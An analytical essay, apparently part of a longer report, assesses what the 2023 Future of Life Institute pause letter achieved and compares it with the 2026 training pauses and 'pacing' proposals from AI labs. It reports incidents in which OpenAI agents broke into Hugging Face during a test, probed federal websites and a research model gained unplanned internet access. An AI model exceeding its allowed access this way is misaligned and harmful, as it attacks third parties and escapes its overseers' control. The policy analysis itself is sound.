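Tegmark's claim that two-thirds of Americans wanted "some kind of pause" probably refers to an AIPI poll from September. According to FLI's fact sheet, 67% of voters wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China. Such a limit might require a pause, but voters who favour the limit do not necessarily favour a pause.

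These opinions may not have mattered much to politicians, either. AI Impacts found that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue, and that Americans worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Tegmark thought politicians only had to listen to public opinion, but voters who care more about other issues put little pressure on them to act on AI.

### Did it change policy?

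Brakel told the British government that the letter had "sparked" US Senate hearings, a formal reply from the European Parliament and a call from UNESCO. The European reply has the clearest link to the letter. However, according to The Jerusalem Post, it came from only twelve of the Parliament's roughly 700 members, all of them working on AI legislation. They rejected some of FLI's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. One of them, Dragoș Tudorache, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that politicians should take the subject seriously, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*.

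In their reply, Members of the European Parliament (2023) promised that the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, would include rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They also asked the American president and the head of the Commission to convene a global summit on AI.

FLI's September statement correctly listed the strengthening of the AI Act among developments since the letter, but much of the work had begun earlier. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight* reported that the act had been in draft for nearly two years by April 2023, and that a parliamentary committee hoped to agree on its position that month. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that another group of AI experts had called for wider rules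 before the twelve members wrote their reply. Brakel told Hurst that FLI had wanted the act to cover GPT-type systems ever since the Commission proposed it, when the current model was GPT-3. The letter may have made that argument easier to win.

The evidence on the Senate is weaker. Hurst reported that the letter was cited at one hearing, but did not say which. The citation shows that senators or witnesses knew of the letter, but not that it "sparked" hearings that would otherwise not have happened. Congress had other reasons to be interested, including the release of GPT-4 two weeks before the letter. Not all the senators who took an interest agreed with the letter. Mike Rounds, who led the Senate's AI caucus, opposed a pause because he thought China might not observe it and the United States could fall six months to a year behind, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for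 major halt to AI systems*.

FLI had access to the Senate by the autumn. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, Tegmark (2023) addressed one of the AI forums that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held for senators. But FLI had worked on AI policy for years before the letter, so it might have received an invitation without it.

### Hoffman's objection

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" by claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. He said this "hurts the cause," and he thought it made them less credible to AI developers, whose cooperation they needed.

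Hoffman's company was training large models, which gave him an interest in the matter, but he could still be right. FLI had written in March that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide the future of civilisation, and by September it was calling the companies reckless. Developers who believed they were being careful could reasonably take offence.

The charge that FLI claimed to be alone in caring about humanity is less fair. FLI wrote in March that it thought the labs would like to pause, and its letter cited warnings from the labs' own leaders. Three DeepMind researchers are among the prominent signatories, although one of them, Victoria Krakovna, also co-founded FLI. Struckman and Kupiec found that many of the signatories they interviewed sympathised with the developers. The accusation of virtue signalling fits Musk better, since he said he signed for the record and expected nobody to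 agree.

Two months after the letter, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The letter had clearly not deterred the leaders of the big labs from speaking publicly about that risk. But their signatures do not show that they trusted FLI, because the statement came from the Center for AI Safety and did not ask them to stop anything.

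More goodwill probably would not have produced a pause either. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Analytics India Magazine that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. He concluded that someone outside the companies had to be able to make them all stop. If he was right, FLI needed governments more than it needed developers' approval, though governments would still need developers' expertise to write workable rules. FLI seems to have recognised this, since the experts Brakel recommended to the British government included Mustafa Suleyman, from Hoffman's own company.

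## What became of the verdicts and forecasts after September 2023

The finding that nobody had paused remained true until August 2026, when OpenAI halted some of its training after its AI agents had attacked another company. The press had little evidence in 2023 for the claim that development had sped up, but the claim later became true. By September 2026 the heads of several leading labs wanted slower progress, though their proposals differed from the pause FLI had asked for.

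### FLI's review after one year

FLI repeated both findings on 22 March 2024. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". His evidence was their "vast investments in infrastructure" for training ever larger systems. Spending does not measure the pace of progress, so the claim that they had sped up was hardly better supported than in September.

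The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) gave subscribers a more positive account, describing "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum" in policy. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the Bletchley summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act nine days before the letter's first anniversary. Aguirre welcomed all this but thought the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned".

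He had also given up on the labs policing themselves. He wrote that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside", because even companies that took it seriously kept experimenting until the danger was obvious, "only then considering a pause". This fairly describes what OpenAI did two and a half years later.

### When released models passed GPT-4

At the time of FLI's review, it was still arguable whether any released model was clearly more powerful than GPT-4. Gemini Ultra had set records, but by small margins on many tests, and Anthropic's new Claude 3 was roughly level with GPT-4 on most of them.

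The best-known exam for language models, the multiple-choice test MMLU, can't establish the date because models were already scoring close to its practical maximum. That maximum is about 93%, since around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

Anthropic's own capability index separates the models better. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that the index puts GPT-4o at 127 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at 142.5. OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, about a year after the six months ended. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, no serious doubt remained that a released model was more powerful than GPT-4, the letter's threshold. Reporters in September 2023 therefore had no released model that plainly exceeded that threshold, though the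 labs may have been training one.

### The forecasts from the interviews

In September 2023, Aguirre hoped that American AI legislation would pass in 2024. Congress enacted no national safety requirements for frontier models that year and had still enacted none by September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged it to act before adjourning. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". States including California, with SB 53, and New York, with the RAISE Act, have filled part of the gap.

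Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for mandatory national rules, independent assessments, incident reporting, and shared standards for when development should "slow or stop". The rules would apply only to a few frontier labs, much as FLI had said its pause would. His requests were a marked change from Altman's cool reply to the letter in 2023.

The Metaculus forecast that Tegmark had cited, of general AI by 2026, is harder to judge. Metaculus has run separate questions on a weak and a strong version of general AI, and a date that early fits the weak one. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", and Lehane wrote that agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. But Lehane also wrote that AI systems were not yet driving the development of their successors on their own. With less than four weeks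 of 2026 left, the date looks about right if general AI means broad competence, and too early if it means a system that can replace its own developers.

Brakel guessed correctly that "agentic AI" would be the next watchword. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The models of 2023 could not act as agents "in any coherent way" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Three years later, agents were the industry's main product and the reason OpenAI stopped training.

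### Faster progress

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become good at building the next generation of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided outside evidence in November. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

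The outlets had no comparison like this in 2023. It covers only one company, though, and readers cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also does not support Gizmodo's claim of October 2023. The earlier period in the comparison began six months after the letter's deadline, so METR's estimate cannot show whether progress sped up in the summer of 2023.

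### The pauses of 2026

In February, Anthropic moved away from a pause by dropping its unilateral commitments to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models.

OpenAI changed course after an accident in July, when a large group of its agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was also about to finish a new model, Astra. On 7 August Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and was slowing the model's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both developments. The same day ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the company's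 two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, so the product was delayed by at most five weeks.

OpenAI suspended a longer list of work in September. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, instead places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. If OpenAI's dates are right, the pause began five days before the public heard of it.

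OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. On 28 September, in the middle of the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier run of reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation. In 2023, FLI had wanted safety protocols before training resumed. OpenAI conceded that it could not yet make its safety documentation as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power.

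### The calls for a slowdown

Altman had already told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Amodei published his first essay the next day. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Hassabis did too.

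Amodei did not ask anybody to stop. "Pacing", he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. His plan has three parts:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
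- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In his second essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he included speed limits among his principles for a law, to prevent AI from improving itself unchecked.

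He also thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense at the time. He argued that extra time is only useful if researchers have something to do with it, and that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive, cheat or attack in ways worth studying. Examining them for the risks of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". This is a good objection to a pause for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is a weaker objection to the letter as a whole, because FLI also wanted the time for auditors, regulators and shared protocols, which do not require a dangerous model to examine. Three years later, Lehane was still asking for several of them.

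Critics doubted the motive behind Amodei's proposal. Karpf agreed with him about the race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should police itself. Trent argued that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competition. A commercial interest of this kind is a reason to care who sets the limits, though it does not make the proposal wrong. Amodei partly addresses this concern by relying on law for the later steps.

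On 24 September, FLI responded to world leaders who had spoken at the United Nations about a race to superintelligence. It welcomed calls for pacing but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

### How these steps compare with the 2023 request

| | Pause letter, 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All AI labs | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody; frontier companies slow down |
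| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Some reinforcement learning | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Nothing; capabilities improve more slowly |
| For how long | At least six months | Two weeks | Eleven days | No fixed period |
| What triggers it | Nothing further; labs were to stop at once | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking ability | A model's unplanned internet access | Capabilities outrunning safeguards |
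| Who verifies | Not specified | No outside verifier named | No outside verifier named | Embedded outside evaluators |

OpenAI's September pause is the closest match to the one FLI wanted in what it stopped, but it was about a sixteenth as long and no rival joined it. FLI had assumed that competition kept each lab from stopping alone. OpenAI stopped alone twice, but so briefly that it risked little of its position, so the assumption may well hold for a six-month pause.

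The difference in trigger matters more than the difference in length. FLI wanted labs to stop before anything had gone wrong, because of where it argued the technology was heading, whereas OpenAI stopped because of things its own models had done. A company that stops for that reason knows what it has to fix, and can resume when the fix is done instead of on a set date. OpenAI's condition for resuming resembles the letter's lesser-known demand that labs build powerful systems only once they are confident the risks are manageable, although OpenAI itself judged when it had met the condition.

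Verification has improved most since 2023, when the letter did not specify who would do it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators. These arrangements came too late for OpenAI's two pauses. They also let a few chosen outsiders see information that the public cannot, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show.

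### Why training compute now says less

FLI's FAQ had treated the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power. By 2026 the labs were looking for a better one. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on that record, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

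During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. More compute usually lowers the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic that the loss is an excellent research tool but does not measure what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. In the figures that oaoage reproduces, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

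Kaplan thinks a limit on loss could even do harm by pushing labs towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger. Labs could also alter the measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the test format.

Counting the compute of both stages would catch some of what the loss misses. But Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 100 trillion trillion operations to train, less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch found that compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, which would have multiplied it by 64 to 125 over three years. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms, which get more out of each operation, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's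 *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A legal cap at five times GPT-4's compute would have looked strict enough in 2023, but it would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon suffice for dangerous models. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very strongest models to have used more. Compute limits have not disappeared from the law, either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, uses compute thresholds, but the company's own safety policy, the one it applied to Astra, does not depend on them.

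Compute also matters because labs need it to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. Doubling labour alone, for instance by adding AI researchers, raises progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles progress. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to match, which cuts AI's share to less than half and strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

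In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and move most of it away from improving capabilities. This would limit a company's whole research effort, whereas FLI's proxy applied to one training run at a time. In their example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers, so a company could keep its chips and revenue while slowing down. They concede that their basic accounting method would not hold up against a company determined to cheat, but estimate that stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.
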